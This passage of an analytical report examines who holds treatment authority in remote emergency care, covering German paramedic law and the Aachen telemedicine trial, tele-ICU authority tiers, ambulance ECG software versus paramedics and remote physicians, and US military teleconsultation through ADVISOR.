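The law is less clear on whether a paramedic must call a physician at all. The health ministry's draft of July 2020, quoted in a position paper by BV-ÄLRD, the national association of ambulance medical directors, would have allowed independent treatment only if the paramedic could not consult a physician first, in person or remotely. Parliament left such a condition out of the final text because its health committee thought it superfluous. In the committee's view, paramedics may treat independently only where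 a physician can neither treat the patient nor order the measure. That reading leaves little independent authority to a paramedic with a working link to a physician, whereas the plain wording of section 2a preserves that authority until the remote physician begins to provide care.

A medical director's standing procedures, which resemble American standing orders, also let paramedics treat patients without calling the remote physician. Dittmar, Kraus and Graf (2025) explain in *Bundesweiter Vergleich zu heilkundlichen Maßnahmen durch Notfallsanitäterinnen und Notfallsanitäter* that under a standing procedure, the director is responsible for the order and the paramedic for carrying it out. The doses are binding, and the patient need not be in mortal danger. Under section 2a, paramedics are responsible for everything, and any written protocol is only guidance. The research service concluded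 that a paramedic who can apply a standing procedure probably need not involve the remote physician, since the director's advance order already counts as medical care.

In practice, a paramedic may not know which route applies. Dittmar and colleagues reviewed 403 measures in 112 treatment protocols for five common emergencies in all 16 German states. For 60% of the measures, the protocol did not specify whether the paramedic was acting on the director's order or independently. They collected the protocols up to June 2022, and some have changed since. At that time, six states provided for paramedics to give opioids without a physician present. Zur Nieden's 2024 slides include narcotics under standing instructions, so the morphine that required a call in 2012 may no longer require one.

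Paramedics tend to decide for themselves whether to perform the most drastic procedures. In a survey that Dittmar and colleagues cite, Bavaria's medical directors agreed that they could not delegate intubation, relieving pressure in the chest with a needle, or cardioversion, an electric shock that corrects a dangerous heart rhythm. They still wanted paramedics to use some of these procedures, and their list of recommended measures under section 2a, ÄLRD Bayern's *Maßnahmenkatalog zu § 2a NotSanG* (2022), includes cardioversion. A Bavarian paramedic may therefore have to follow an absent director's painkiller dose exactly, but decide alone whether to perform cardioversion.

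The same division would presumably apply to treatment software. Paramedics would have to follow a dosing program the director had issued as a standing procedure, but could overrule it when acting under section 2a. Unless the protocol was labelled, the crew might not know which rule applied.

### A randomized trial of who gets sent

Between August 2018 and September 2019, Aachen's dispatch software randomly assigned severe emergencies either an ambulance and an emergency physician or an ambulance alone, whose crew could reach the remote physician at the push of a button. Kowark, Felzen and colleagues (2023) analysed 3,220 patients in *Telemedical support for prehospital emergency medical service in severe emergencies*. They excluded acute life-threatening cases, such as cardiac arrest and multiple severe injuries, because those patients may need a doctor to treat them in person.

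The main outcome was a new allergic reaction, a fall in blood pressure, breathing failure, or cardiac arrest within 24 hours. A committee that did not know which group a patient was in judged whether the type of response had caused the complication. It attributed one case to the response, in the remote group. The trial set out to show that the remote service was no more than 1.5 percentage points worse, and it did so easily.

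The standard was loose, however. Kowark and colleagues had expected complications in about 2% of patients in the conventional group and found none that they could attribute to the response. When complications are that rare, a service could cause many times more of them than the one it is compared with and still meet the standard. More patients in the remote group died before leaving hospital (2.7% against 1.8%), but the difference could easily be due to chance, and deaths within 30 and 90 days were slightly less common in that group.

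The trial also compared two ways of sending help rather than remote doctors with doctors at the scene, because paramedics in the remote group handled most patients alone. They decided that 58% of patients needed no physician, compared with 6% in the conventional group. The button partly explains the gap, because a paramedic who could call at any moment had little reason to involve a doctor early. In the conventional group, the physician often arrived before or with the crew, so the paramedics had little chance to cancel.

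Among patients whom a physician treated, the remote doctors took more complete histories. They recorded allergies in 89% of cases, against 61% for doctors at the scene. They also spent less time per case, about 17 minutes instead of 28. The on-screen checklist may well explain the better histories, and the groups were no longer comparable because paramedics had chosen which patients the remote doctors would see. Across all patients, the remote group received fewer ECGs and intravenous lines.

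The single attributed complication is the result most relevant to authority. Paramedics treated a patient with dangerously high blood pressure without involving the remote physician, and they did not give the drugs that guidelines required. The patient's heart later stopped because of bleeding in the brain. The remote physician had the legal power to order the treatment, but the paramedics decided whether to call. An army could give its remote physicians final authority over a pump and still find that medics rarely call them.

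### Whether the adviser must be a physician

Germany's disaster units rely on volunteers, many with only about three months of medical training. Walter, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Telemedicine in Disaster Medicine*, tested whether an experienced paramedic could guide these volunteers remotely as well as a physician could. They ran the test during a seven-and-a-half-hour mass-casualty exercise in Hamburg in March 2024, with 151 simulated patients in seven treatment tents. In the tents with remote support, a technician with a body camera, headset and tablet stayed in continuous contact with a remote adviser.

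| Highest-qualified adviser | Tents | Indicated treatments ordered or given | Patients in pain who got pain relief ordered or given | Median minutes to first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician in the tent | 1 | 22 of 39 (56%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 9.5 |
| Remote physician | 2 | 28 of 49 (57%) | 22 of 37 (59%) | 6.7, or 10.1 counting link failures |
| Remote paramedic | 2 | 23 of 45 (51%) | 21 of 35 (60%) | 8.6, or 19.3 counting link failures |
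| None (technicians alone) | 2 | 3 of 40 (8%) | 2 of 29 (7%) | 4.6 |

The remote paramedics appeared to do almost as well as the physicians, and the unsupported technicians far worse than everyone else, but both comparisons need qualifying.

The technicians could not legally give pain relief on their own. Pain relief made up about three-quarters of the indicated treatments that Walter and colleagues counted, so their low score reflects a lack of permission at least as much as any lack of knowledge. A standing order for painkillers might have closed much of the gap without an adviser.

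A mobile team with an emergency physician also supported all four tents that had remote advisers. It placed 7 of the 21 orders for pain relief in the remote paramedics' tents and 3 of the 22 in the remote physicians' tents. Excluding those orders, remote paramedics addressed pain in 40% of the patients who needed it and remote physicians in 51%. That gap could be due to chance. The simulation had only seven tents, one of them with a physician inside, so one unusually good or bad team could have shifted any of the results. One of the unsupported tents had also asked not to receive the most urgent patients. Walter and colleagues say they have not shown that remote paramedics and remote physicians are equivalent.

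The exercise makes it plausible that an experienced paramedic can give useful remote advice on common injuries, with a physician in reserve for harder ones, but it leaves the legal question open. The act's rules on treatment describe paramedics treating patients themselves and carrying out physicians' orders, but not a paramedic in one building ordering a less qualified person in another to inject an opioid. An army that wanted senior medics as remote advisers would have to authorise them in writing to give such orders.

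### Authority by tiers in intensive care

In a remote intensive care unit, specialist doctors and nurses in one office watch patients in several hospitals through monitors, records and cameras. Each patient's own doctor, who is on the ward or on call, chooses a tier of authority for the remote team. At the lowest tier, the remote doctor may act without asking only when the patient's life is in danger. At the highest, the remote doctor may change any treatment. Some programmes add a middle tier that lets the remote team make small corrections or apply agreed protocols.

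The tiers settle arguments about authority before an emergency rather than during one. The bedside doctor can set them up by giving away his or her own authority, but a medic could not do so alone because a medic's authority is only delegated. For the casualty in the truck, the unit's medical director would have to decide before the mission which changes a distant specialist could order and which needed the director's consent.

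In *Association of Telemedicine for Remote Monitoring of Intensive Care Patients With Mortality, Complications, and Length of Stay*, Thomas, Lucke and colleagues (2009) studied six intensive care units in five American hospitals before and after a remote team began work. Bedside doctors gave the team full treatment authority for 655 patients, or 31%. For the other 69%, the team could intervene only in life-threatening events. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 12.0% to 9.9%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how ill patients were. The sickest patients seemed to benefit from the remote team, while less sick patients did no better or somewhat worse.

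*Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients* (Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues, 2024) reports on TELESCOPE, a Brazilian trial that is the stronger test because it randomly assigned whole intensive care units. In 15 of the 30 units, a remote specialist led the team's daily discussion of each patient by video on weekdays. These units also received treatment protocols and regular feedback on their performance. The specialist advised the local doctors, who continued to treat the patients. More than 15,000 patients took part in the trial after the programme began. Stays in intensive care were no shorter in the units with a remote specialist than in the others, and deaths in hospital did not differ significantly.

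### Whether authority explains the results

A third study, *Hospital Mortality, Length of Stay, and Preventable Complications Among Critically Ill Patients Before and After Tele-ICU Reengineering of Critical Care Processes* (Lilly and colleagues, 2011), followed 6,290 patients at an American academic hospital. The remote team intervened directly when a patient was unstable and the bedside staff were slow to respond. Deaths in hospital fell from 13.6% to 11.8%, and the improvement was much larger after adjustment for differences between the patients. Together, the three studies could suggest that authority improves outcomes, since the benefit was clear where the remote team could act, uncertain where it was mostly confined to emergencies, and absent where specialists only advised.

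The benefit to the sickest patients in the study by Thomas and colleagues also fits this pattern. These patients have the most emergencies, and in an emergency the remote team could act for any patient, regardless of tier.

But the programmes differed in much more than authority. Lilly's remote team also checked whether staff followed best practice, reviewed the plans for patients admitted at night, and monitored alarms. Any of these could have saved lives even if nobody ever contested an order. The Brazilian specialists joined one discussion a day and were absent at night and at weekends, so they might have achieved little even with full authority. The two American studies compared patients before and after the change, and hospitals often improve over time for other reasons.

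Comparing the two tiers within one hospital would not show whether formal authority improves outcomes either, because bedside doctors choose the tier. Those who grant full authority may be the ones who already trust the remote team, answer its calls and act on its suggestions. Their patients might do better even if the remote doctor never used that authority. To separate the effect of authority from that of trust, researchers would have to give similar units the same remote team, equipment and hours, then randomly assign which units granted full authority. None of the three studies did this.

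The German studies have a similar gap. A remote order in Aachen gave the paramedic both expert advice and legal permission, so better treatment could have come from either. Kim and colleagues found that, across ambulance telemedicine more widely, differences in crews' skill and patients' illness also made it hard to isolate any effect on outcomes. The Aachen researchers did not count how often paramedics objected to remote orders, or who turned out to be right. A unit deciding whether its remote physician may overrule a medic about the pump would want those figures most of all.

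## Ambulance ECG software: machine, paramedic and cardiologist

Researchers have counted how often remote physicians overruled the software on one ambulance decision, and judged whether the physicians were right. The decision is whether to activate a catheter laboratory, which means calling in its staff while the patient is still on the way. Ambulance crews record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, from patients with chest pain. If a clot has blocked a heart artery, the patient should go straight to the laboratory, where a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the arteries, takes X-ray pictures (an angiogram) and clears the blockage. Software, a paramedic and a remote physician may each judge whether the ECG justifies activation, and the angiogram usually shows who was right.

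### From the electrodes to the laboratory

European guidelines recommend that crews record and interpret the ECG within ten minutes of reaching the patient (Tomczak, Gawinski and colleagues, 2026, *Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes*). The crew attaches the electrodes, and software in the monitor prints an interpretation. Conventional criteria are based on ST elevation, in which one segment of each heartbeat's trace sits a set number of millimetres above the baseline. Doctors call a heart attack with this sign a STEMI.

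A poor recording can mislead everyone who reads it afterwards. *Assessment of the Technical Interpretability of Prehospital ECGs*, a small French study, reported that only 87 of 118 ambulance ECGs (74%) met the technical criteria, even after the researchers dropped one criterion and excluded the harder traces.

The paramedic may read the trace next, though some are not allowed to and few get much practice. Ambulance technicians in one Montreal system learned to record ECGs but not to interpret them. *Significant benefits of new communication technology for time delay management* reports that a paramedic sees a suspected STEMI only once every one or two months, whereas hospitals with a catheter laboratory see one daily.

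The crew then transmits the trace to a physician, who may also phone to ask about the patient. If the physician agrees that an artery is probably blocked, a call to the hospital operator can summon the whole laboratory team. A cardiologist can still cancel the call-out later. In Montreal, cardiologists typically did not see the ECG until they reached the hospital, after the rest of the team had also been called in.

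### Who activates the laboratory

Services have given almost every combination of machine and people the power to activate the catheterization laboratory. In 2010, a Montreal hospital had technicians activate it if the monitor printed "acute myocardial infarction" for a patient with chest pain or breathlessness. No physician checked the trace before the patient arrived. *Prehospital STEMI Referral Systems and Sex-Related Bias in Canada* reports a survey answered by 17 laboratory directors. Ten of their centres (59%) relied on a physician's review in real time, and six of the other seven relied on automated interpretation.

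Ambulance crews can also activate the catheterization laboratory themselves. At 14 North Carolina hospitals in 2008 and 2009, emergency medical services initiated 29% of 3,973 activations, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Rates of Cardiac Catheterization Cancelation for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction After Activation* (2011). A rural Minnesota programme, described in *Helicopter EMS Transport Outcomes Literature*, required both the paramedic and the computer to identify ST elevation. Because either can block activation, this rule should prevent some false activations, but a heart attack that either one misses will not trigger the protocol.

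In Sydney, a printed STEMI statement from the software obliged the crew to transmit the ECG to the cardiologist on call, who made the decision. An expert who sees only the positive readings can prevent false activations but cannot find the heart attacks that the software missed. Dutch paramedics have consulted experts about a different group, patients whose automated reading was inconclusive, as described in *e-Transmission of ECGs for expert consultation results in improved triage and treatment* (Anroedh, Kardys and colleagues, 2018).

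Tomczak and colleagues report that, under European and American guidelines, automated ECG readings should support clinical decisions, not replace them. That principle doesn't settle whether the paramedic at the scene or the remote physician should make those decisions.

### What physician review changed

Software of the 2000s and 2010s missed many heart attacks that physicians found obvious. NEJM Clinician describes a study of 200 ambulance ECGs from Ohio. Half came from patients whom emergency physicians had diagnosed with STEMI from the same trace, and the software flagged only 58 of those 100. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* adds that it raised no false alarms among the other 100 patients. Often the software gave no diagnosis and printed "data quality prohibits interpretation". A hundred patients without STEMI are too few to show how many false alarms a busy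 service would get, since even a 1% error rate would produce many over thousands of calls.

The clearest comparison of software with and without a physician comes from Montreal. *Effect of Real-Time Physician Oversight of Prehospital STEMI Diagnosis* (Boivin-Proulx, Matteau and colleagues, 2021) compared two hospitals that used the same recording technology. At one, the software's statement activated the laboratory, while at the other an emergency physician first reviewed the trace and spoke to the technician.

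| | Software alone | Emergency physician reviews first |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 311 | 117 |
| Inappropriate: no ST elevation on the ECG | 23 (7%) | 3 (3%) |
| Of these, errors by the software | 7 | 0 |
| Of these, errors by people | 16 | 3 |
| False positive: ST elevation, but no matching blockage | 11 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
| Median time from first contact to treating the artery | 76 minutes | 86 minutes |
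| Patients treated within 90 minutes | 76% | 60% |

The fall in inappropriate activations could be due to chance. Most inappropriate activations came from people breaking the protocol, for example by recording an ECG from a patient without chest pain or breathlessness. The protocol also excluded patients with a heart rate above 140, and software could check that limit without a physician.

Patients waited about ten minutes longer at the second hospital, where a physician reviewed the ECG, but review may not account for all of the difference. That hospital served an area 45 times as large, and its median ambulance journey was six minutes longer, although this difference could also be due to chance. *The appropriateness of single page of activation of the cardiac catheterization laboratory* cites a separate estimate that hospitals save 8.2 minutes on average by letting emergency physicians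 activate without consulting a cardiologist, so review could plausibly add several minutes. The reviewing physicians in Montreal also overruled the software twice when it was right.

Cardiologists made far more difference in Sydney than in Montreal. Faour, Pahn and colleagues (2022), in *Late Outcomes of Patients With Prehospital ST-Segment Elevation*, examined 1,033 patients whose ECGs the software had labelled STEMI between 2010 and 2016. The cardiologists activated the catheterisation laboratory for 569 and declined for 464. They declined 111 because the trace did not meet the criteria, 107 because of bundle-branch block, a conduction fault, and 66 because the recording was poor. Montreal's protocol excluded some of these patients, including those with left bundle-branch block, and the two cities used different monitors. A service therefore cannot assume that software will perform as it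 did elsewhere.

Two of the Sydney researchers later judged each decision without seeing the angiograms. They concluded that the cardiologists had correctly declined 445 of 459 inappropriate activations and wrongly declined 19 of 574 appropriate ones. A refusal counted as wrong only if the patient's symptoms were less than 12 hours old, the ECG met the STEMI criteria or an accepted equivalent, and nothing ruled out an emergency angiogram. Altogether, 68 of the declined patients had a final diagnosis of STEMI.

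Within two years, 23% of the declined patients had died, compared with 7.9% of those sent to the laboratory. Refusing the angiogram probably did not cause most of that gap. The declined patients were older and had more previous illness, and the excess deaths came mainly from non-cardiovascular causes.

### What AI adds

Newer programs learn from whole ECG traces instead of applying fixed millimetre thresholds. They look for an acutely blocked artery (an occlusion), whether or not the trace shows ST elevation. Choi, Seyam and colleagues report in *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (2026) that a quarter to a third of patients diagnosed with a heart attack without ST elevation have a blocked artery.

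Several recent studies applied AI to old ECGs from patients for whom the catheterization laboratory had already been activated. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* reports the largest result for an entire registry, covering 2,523 American patients. The AI flagged 93.8% of the 2,076 whose heart attack had a visible cause in an artery, and was correctly negative for 79.7% of the 133 who had no heart attack.

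The American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) describes 1,032 activations at three centres. Angiograms and blood tests confirmed a STEMI in 601. The AI identified 553 of these from the first ECG, compared with 427 for standard triage. The reported false positive rate, calculated as a share of all 1,032 patients, fell from 41.8% to 7.9%. Choi and colleagues give the AI's specificity as 81%, so it would still have sent about 82 of the 431 patients without a STEMI to the laboratory.

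In their Houston study, *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025) tested an AI on 304 activations, 57% of them for patients who had arrived by ambulance. The AI gave a negative reading for 86 of the 118 false activations, but also for 20 of the 186 patients with a real occlusion. If it had had the power to cancel activations, it would have wrongly cancelled about one for every four it rightly cancelled. A hospital can lower the AI's threshold to miss fewer occlusions, but this causes more false alarms. Cooper and colleagues recommend the AI as an aid, not as a stand-alone test.

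These studies cannot show how many heart attacks everyone missed, because they include only patients for whom someone activated the laboratory. Choi and colleagues describe a study better designed for that purpose. In it, Al-Zaiti and colleagues developed a program using data from 4,026 ambulance patients with chest pain, regardless of what happened to them next. At two further sites, the program distinguished blocked from open arteries better than clinicians or commercial software. It placed 69% of patients in a low-risk group, with a false-negative rate of 1.3%.

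Few studies compare ECG software directly with paramedics. Choi and colleagues summarise one study of 117 patients for whom paramedics intended to activate the catheterisation laboratory. The AI missed none of the 48 occlusions and cut false activations by 34 percentage points compared with the paramedics' judgement. The ordinary ST-elevation criteria cut them by 27 points but missed six occlusions. With only 48 occlusions, the AI's true miss rate could still be around 6%. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog has proposed a more useful test of who should have authority, in which several trained medics would read old ECGs without seeing the computer's answer or the outcome, and all three would then be compared.

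In the ARISE randomized trial, patients received treatment sooner when hospital doctors were given AI alerts. The trial enrolled 43,234 people, but its main comparison included 137 emergency patients with STEMI at one centre. Because it took place in hospital, it cannot show whether a paramedic should be able to overrule the software in an ambulance.

### A worked example

Suppose crews record ECGs from 10,000 patients with chest pain and 5% have a blocked artery, so 500 need the laboratory and 9,500 do not. The software flags 80% of the blocked arteries (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 94% of the other patients (its specificity). Both figures are close to those Choi and colleagues report for an AI model tested on 3,254 ECGs.

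The software flags 400 of the 500 blocked arteries and misses 100. It also flags 6% of the other 9,500 patients, which is 570 false alarms. So only 41% of its 970 alarms are real, even though both accuracy figures look good. If 20% of the patients had a blocked artery, 77% of the alarms would be real. This share varies in practice. *Prehospital management of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome* lists ambulance studies in which 7% of patients had STEMI in Singapore, 18% in a German district and 74% in Japan.

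In the next scenario, a remote physician reviews every alarm before activation. We assume that the physician rejects two-thirds of the false alarms, a rate between the Montreal and Sydney results, and wrongly rejects 5% of the real ones, slightly more than the Sydney researchers counted. We also assume that 10% of transmissions fail, far more than in Aachen, to make the effect easy to see. When a transmission fails, the service must choose whether the crew activates on the software's alarm alone or waits until a physician has seen the trace.

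| Arrangement | Blocked arteries sent to the laboratory | Blocked arteries missed | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 400 | 100 | 570 |
| Physician reviews every alarm | 380 | 120 | 190 |
| 10% of transmissions fail, and the crew activates for those | 382 | 118 | 228 |
| 10% of transmissions fail, and the crew does not activate for those | 342 | 158 | 171 |

Physician review prevents 380 false activations and causes 20 more misses, a ratio of 19 to 1. It also delays treatment for the 380 patients whose activation the physician approves. A service could avoid the delay by activating at once and letting the physician cancel during the drive, but every false alarm would then disturb the laboratory staff. Boivin-Proulx and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that physicians review only the ECGs most likely to cause a false activation. In Montreal, inappropriate activations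 were more common among patients aged 75 or over and those with known coronary disease.

The physician never sees the ECGs of the 100 patients whose blocked arteries the software missed. Somebody would have to read all 9,030 negative ECGs to find them. If the physician did this and recognised half of the missed cases, but wrongly activated the laboratory for 1% of the other patients in this group, misses would fall from 120 to 70 and false activations would rise from 190 to about 279. The physician would also have more than ten times as many ECGs to read.

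When transmission fails, the rule on who may activate the laboratory matters more than the software's accuracy. The failure affects 97 alarms, of which 40 are real and 57 false. Compared with letting the crew activate, requiring a physician's approval denies the 40 patients with real alarms direct access to the laboratory but avoids 57 false activations. A paramedic who could read ECGs might do better than either fixed rule by approving most of the real alarms and rejecting some of the false ones.

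### The cost of countermanding in each direction

A wrong activation brings staff in, possibly at night, and may subject the patient to an unnecessary invasive test. If the laboratory has only one team, another patient may have to wait. A wrong cancellation leaves the artery blocked while heart muscle dies. The Christ Hospital reports that mortality is three times as high when restoring blood flow takes more than 90 minutes, although some of the difference may be because sicker patients take longer to treat. Accepting nineteen false activations to avoid one miss may well be justified, but a service with a single exhausted team could reasonably disagree.

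Hospitals find wrong activations easily because the angiogram shows an open artery within about an hour. Wrong cancellations are harder to detect because the patient may not get an angiogram until days later, after the clot has partly dissolved, or may go home without one.

McLaren's *False cath lab activation or false cancellation?* describes a 40-year-old with sudden chest pain. The paramedics suspected a blockage affecting the back of the heart and took the patient straight to the catheter laboratory. Software labelled the next ECG "nonspecific", and the cardiologist sent the patient to the emergency department because the trace did not meet the STEMI criteria. An emergency physician there alerted cardiology again, but cardiology again declined an emergency angiogram. Hours later, doctors found an artery 99% blocked. The discharge diagnosis was a heart attack without ST elevation, so anyone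 reading the hospital's statistics would conclude that the paramedics had been wrong and the cardiologist right.

McLaren chose the case to support his argument for abandoning the STEMI criteria, and one case cannot show how common such errors are. His complaint about the statistics is stronger, because researchers who count a cancellation as wrong only when the ECG met the criteria exclude the patients whom the criteria overlook. He cites a study by Lange, Conte and colleagues (2018), *Cancellation of the Cardiac Catheterization Lab After Activation for ST-Segment–Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, in which only 1% of cancellations met a narrow definition of inappropriate, yet 10% of the patients needed a procedure to open an artery. In Sydney, 53 of the 464 declined patients (11%) had such a procedure during the same hospital stay. Some of those procedures could safely have waited, so the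 true rate of wrong cancellation probably lies between the rate under the narrow definition and the rate of procedures.

Cancellations are also rare at some hospitals, which makes them harder to study. Cardiologists cancelled five of Cooper's 304 activations, and one of those five patients had an occlusion. Failed transmissions are even harder to study. *Push Notifications Reduce Emergency Department Response Times* included only ECGs that the computer had labelled STEMI and that reached the hospital, so it could not measure how often the software missed a STEMI or a transmission failed. To measure how often it cancels wrongly, a service has to follow up every patient it declined, including those whose ECG never arrived.

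### Where a wounded soldier differs

An ECG reader has only to judge whether an artery is blocked, and an angiogram can check that judgment fairly clearly. But Choi and colleagues warn that the same program can appear more or less sensitive depending on how researchers define an occlusion. There is no comparable test for the pump in the truck. If the soldier dies, an autopsy may not show whether the medic or the physician was right about the pressure. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can calculate the pump's sensitivity or count the wrong countermands.

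The remote physician also sees the same ECG that the software analysed, so distance is a relatively small handicap, but the ECG is not always enough. Sydney's cardiologists declined 25 patients for lacking symptoms of a heart attack and 26 for severe illness or advanced age, which they could not have learned from the ECG. A physician advising on the pump depends far more on the medic's account.

If a physician wrongly cancels an activation, the heart patient still reaches a hospital, where other doctors can look again, as the emergency physician did in McLaren's case. In Montreal the median journey took about 30 minutes. A soldier who waits many hours for evacuation may have only the same medic and the same physician on the phone.

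## Military teleconsultation: advice without command

A US medic facing a long wait for evacuation can phone ADVISOR (Advanced Virtual Support for Operational Forces), a military service that connects deployed caregivers with specialists day and night. The specialist only recommends treatment, and the caregiver beside the casualty remains responsible for the result. By contrast, the physician who directs an American ambulance crew by radio can order treatment, as can the remote physician in Aachen.

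### From one intensive care line to many specialties

ADVISOR grew out of a smaller service called Virtual Critical Care Consultation (VC3). Military clinicians working on prolonged field care began designing VC3 in August 2015 with critical care physicians at the US Army Institute of Surgical Research. *Telemedicine to Reduce Medical Risk in Austere Medical Environments* (Powell, McLeroy and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting service, which let special operations medics reach an intensive care doctor at any hour by phone or e-mail. Jeremy Pamplin, who directed the intensive care unit at the institute's burn centre, wanted a cheap, simple tool for inexperienced caregivers with critically ill patients, according to *VC3 Project Designed to Improve Patient Outcomes*, published by the Army's medical research command (USAMRDC).

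The slides *Telemedicine to Reduce Medical Risk in Austere Environments* (2017) describe how calls were routed. A caller heard a recorded greeting and pressed any number. The system rang the first critical care physician on the roster and then the second. If neither answered, it rang the nurses' station in the burn unit, and a recording told the caller to ask for a critical care physician, not a burn surgeon.

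The service now covers much more than intensive care. In September 2023, the Joint Trauma System, the US military's organisation for improving trauma care, published *Telemedicine Guidance in the Deployed Setting* (Robbins, Pamplin and colleagues, 2023). The guideline lists specialties that include trauma surgery, burns, toxicology, infectious disease, newborn care and veterinary medicine for military dogs. If the caller needs a specialty that is not listed, the call goes to the emergency department of a major military hospital, which finds the right person.

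Routine questions go through a web portal, where a specialist should reply within 24 hours. Urgent questions and emergencies go by phone. Robbins and colleagues class a case as an emergency if, for example, systolic blood pressure is below 90 or a head injury has left the patient less than fully conscious. The casualty in the truck could easily meet both conditions.

Few people have used the phone line. *Advanced Virtual Support for Operational Forces*, by McLeroy, Kile and colleagues, reports 156 real-world calls between 2017 and 2020, about one a week. The ambulance physicians' line in Massachusetts took 519 in one year. Some of the difference must reflect how many patients each service covered, and some deployed caregivers will have phoned a doctor they already knew. Robbins and colleagues also blame military culture. The armed forces train and test medical staff as individuals who should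 succeed on their own, so a caregiver may find it hard to recognise when to ask for help.

### How a call runs

The caregiver first tells the call agent whether the case is a real patient or a training exercise, names the specialty needed, and leaves a call-back number. Ideally the specialist has already received photographs of the wounds, the vital signs chart, the equipment and the surroundings, which help the specialist avoid recommending something the caregiver lacks the means to do. A photograph of a chart needs to be at least about 500 kilobytes to be legible, and can take a while to send over a poor connection.

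Both people then work through a script. It has space for the equipment at hand and for notes on the specialist's advice, and it ends with a prompt in capital letters to read the advice back. Robbins and colleagues recommend pausing throughout the conversation for read-back and clarification. Afterwards the specialist writes up the consultation and sends the caregiver a summary of the recommendations. The caregiver still has to keep the casualty's record.

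A real consultation takes three live conversations on average, often with messages in between. The caregiver fills in missing information as it becomes available, and the specialist may refine or reverse the earlier advice. A blood pressure target set for a pump in the first conversation may therefore be out of date by the third. The read-back and the written summary let the caregiver and the specialist check that they mean the same target, though the summary may arrive after the caregiver has had to act.

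Prolonged Field Care's *Telemedicine*, a page of advice from practitioners, recommends keeping a copy of the script in the medic's bag, in each truck and beside the phone in the operations centre. It also recommends that medics and physicians rehearse with the radios and phones they will use. They should meet beforehand if they can, because a medic may be reluctant to call a stranger. If someone senior in the chain of command wants a report while the medic is busy, the team leader should take a message.

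The two sources differ a little on who should phone the physician. Prolonged Field Care expects the medic to do so, and warns against arrangements that make the medic run across the camp to reach a phone. Robbins and colleagues put lifesaving treatment ahead of calling for help, and suggest that a teammate might phone while the medic works. This frees the medic's hands but adds another person who can mishear a dose. In the truck, where the medic is trying to stop the bleeding, somebody else may have to read the pump's screen aloud to the physician.

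### Where responsibility lies

In a passage about preparation, Robbins and colleagues write that "the safety and quality of care is the responsibility of the local caregiver". They argue that the unit therefore needs tested ways to reach a physician and a backup if the first one fails. They did not write the sentence as a rule for settling disputes, and the guideline does not claim to define a standard of care or to replace clinical judgement.

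If the caregiver is responsible for the quality of care, a specialist's recommendation cannot excuse acting against clear evidence at the scene. It would also be odd to hold caregivers responsible while denying them the right to decline the advice. The most natural reading is therefore that the medic may say no to an ADVISOR specialist, although the guideline is not worded that way.

The word "caregiver" covers more people than "medic". Robbins and colleagues define the local caregiver as the person looking after the patient who starts the consultation, "not necessarily someone with medical training". If the medic is dead or busy with another casualty, the caregiver could be a rifleman who has never seen an infusion pump and has every reason to do whatever the physician tells him. For him, there is almost no practical difference between advice and an order, even if the difference matters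 a great deal to an investigator afterwards.

### Consultants and supervising physicians

A medic also answers to a supervising physician, who may be hundreds of kilometres away and may have no particular knowledge of head injuries. The arrangements in the 75th Ranger Regiment show how this physician's position differs from the consultant's:

| | Consultant reached through ADVISOR | Physician who supervises a Ranger medic |
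|---|---|---|
| Start of the relationship | The caregiver calls for help with a patient | The regiment places the medic under the physician before the mission |
| Power over what the medic may do | None under the guideline | Grants the medic a scope of practice |
| Form of the physician's instructions | Recommendations, followed by a written summary | Standing orders, and direct orders when the medic calls |
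| Responsibility | The local caregiver is responsible for safety and quality | A physician exercising medical control states that he or she accepts responsibility and liability |

The same doctor can be a supervisor to some medics and a consultant to others. A battalion surgeon supervises the battalion's own medics, but may also take shifts as a consultant and advise medics from other units. The medic needs to know in which role the doctor is speaking. The doctor can help by calling advice a suggestion when consulting and by using the word "order" when supervising.

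The Army's general rules for supervising clinical staff are in AR 40-68, its regulation on clinical quality management. In July 2023 the US Department of Defense told the Army, Navy and Air Force to bring their clinical quality policies for field hospitals, ships and other operational settings into line with newer Defense Health Agency procedures, but set no deadline. The Army and Air Force had still not issued updated policies by March 2026, though the Navy had issued several, according to *Military Health Care* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

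Since October 2025, the Department has let a provider's clinical privileges (permission to perform particular services) apply throughout the military health system, so a surgeon no longer needs new approval when moving from a hospital to a field unit. The change does not give providers authority over another unit's medics.

A consultant may recommend something that the medic has no permission to do. Robbins and colleagues describe teleconsultation as a way to "effectively increase scope of practice". This is a reasonable description of ability, since medics with a surgeon on the phone can do things they could not do alone, but it is less convincing as a description of permission. The American ambulance policies do not let a physician widen a paramedic's scope over the phone, and a Ranger medic who wanted to go beyond standing orders might have to make two calls, one to a specialist to learn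 what the casualty needs and another to a medical director for permission to do it.

Two calls may take longer than the casualty has. The two physicians may also disagree, and the guideline has no procedure for resolving that. The medic's permission comes from the supervisor, so the supervisor's answer would presumably prevail, even though the consultant may know far more about the injury. A unit could avoid some of these conflicts by agreeing on tiers of authority before the mission, as hospitals with remote intensive care do.

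### How advice changes evacuation

Consultants have considerable influence but no power to command. Robbins and colleagues report that teleconsultation alters the local caregiver's evacuation plan in more than half of cases. A specialist may persuade the caregiver to ask for faster transport or a critical care team on the aircraft, to accept slower transport, or to keep the patient where he is.

They cite three studies for that figure. One is the ADVISOR summary, but the second covers a written consultation system in Iraq and Syria, and the third reviews 1,000 written consultations about children in the Pacific. A medic with a bleeding casualty can't wait for a written reply as those caregivers could, so the share for emergency phone calls could be higher or lower.

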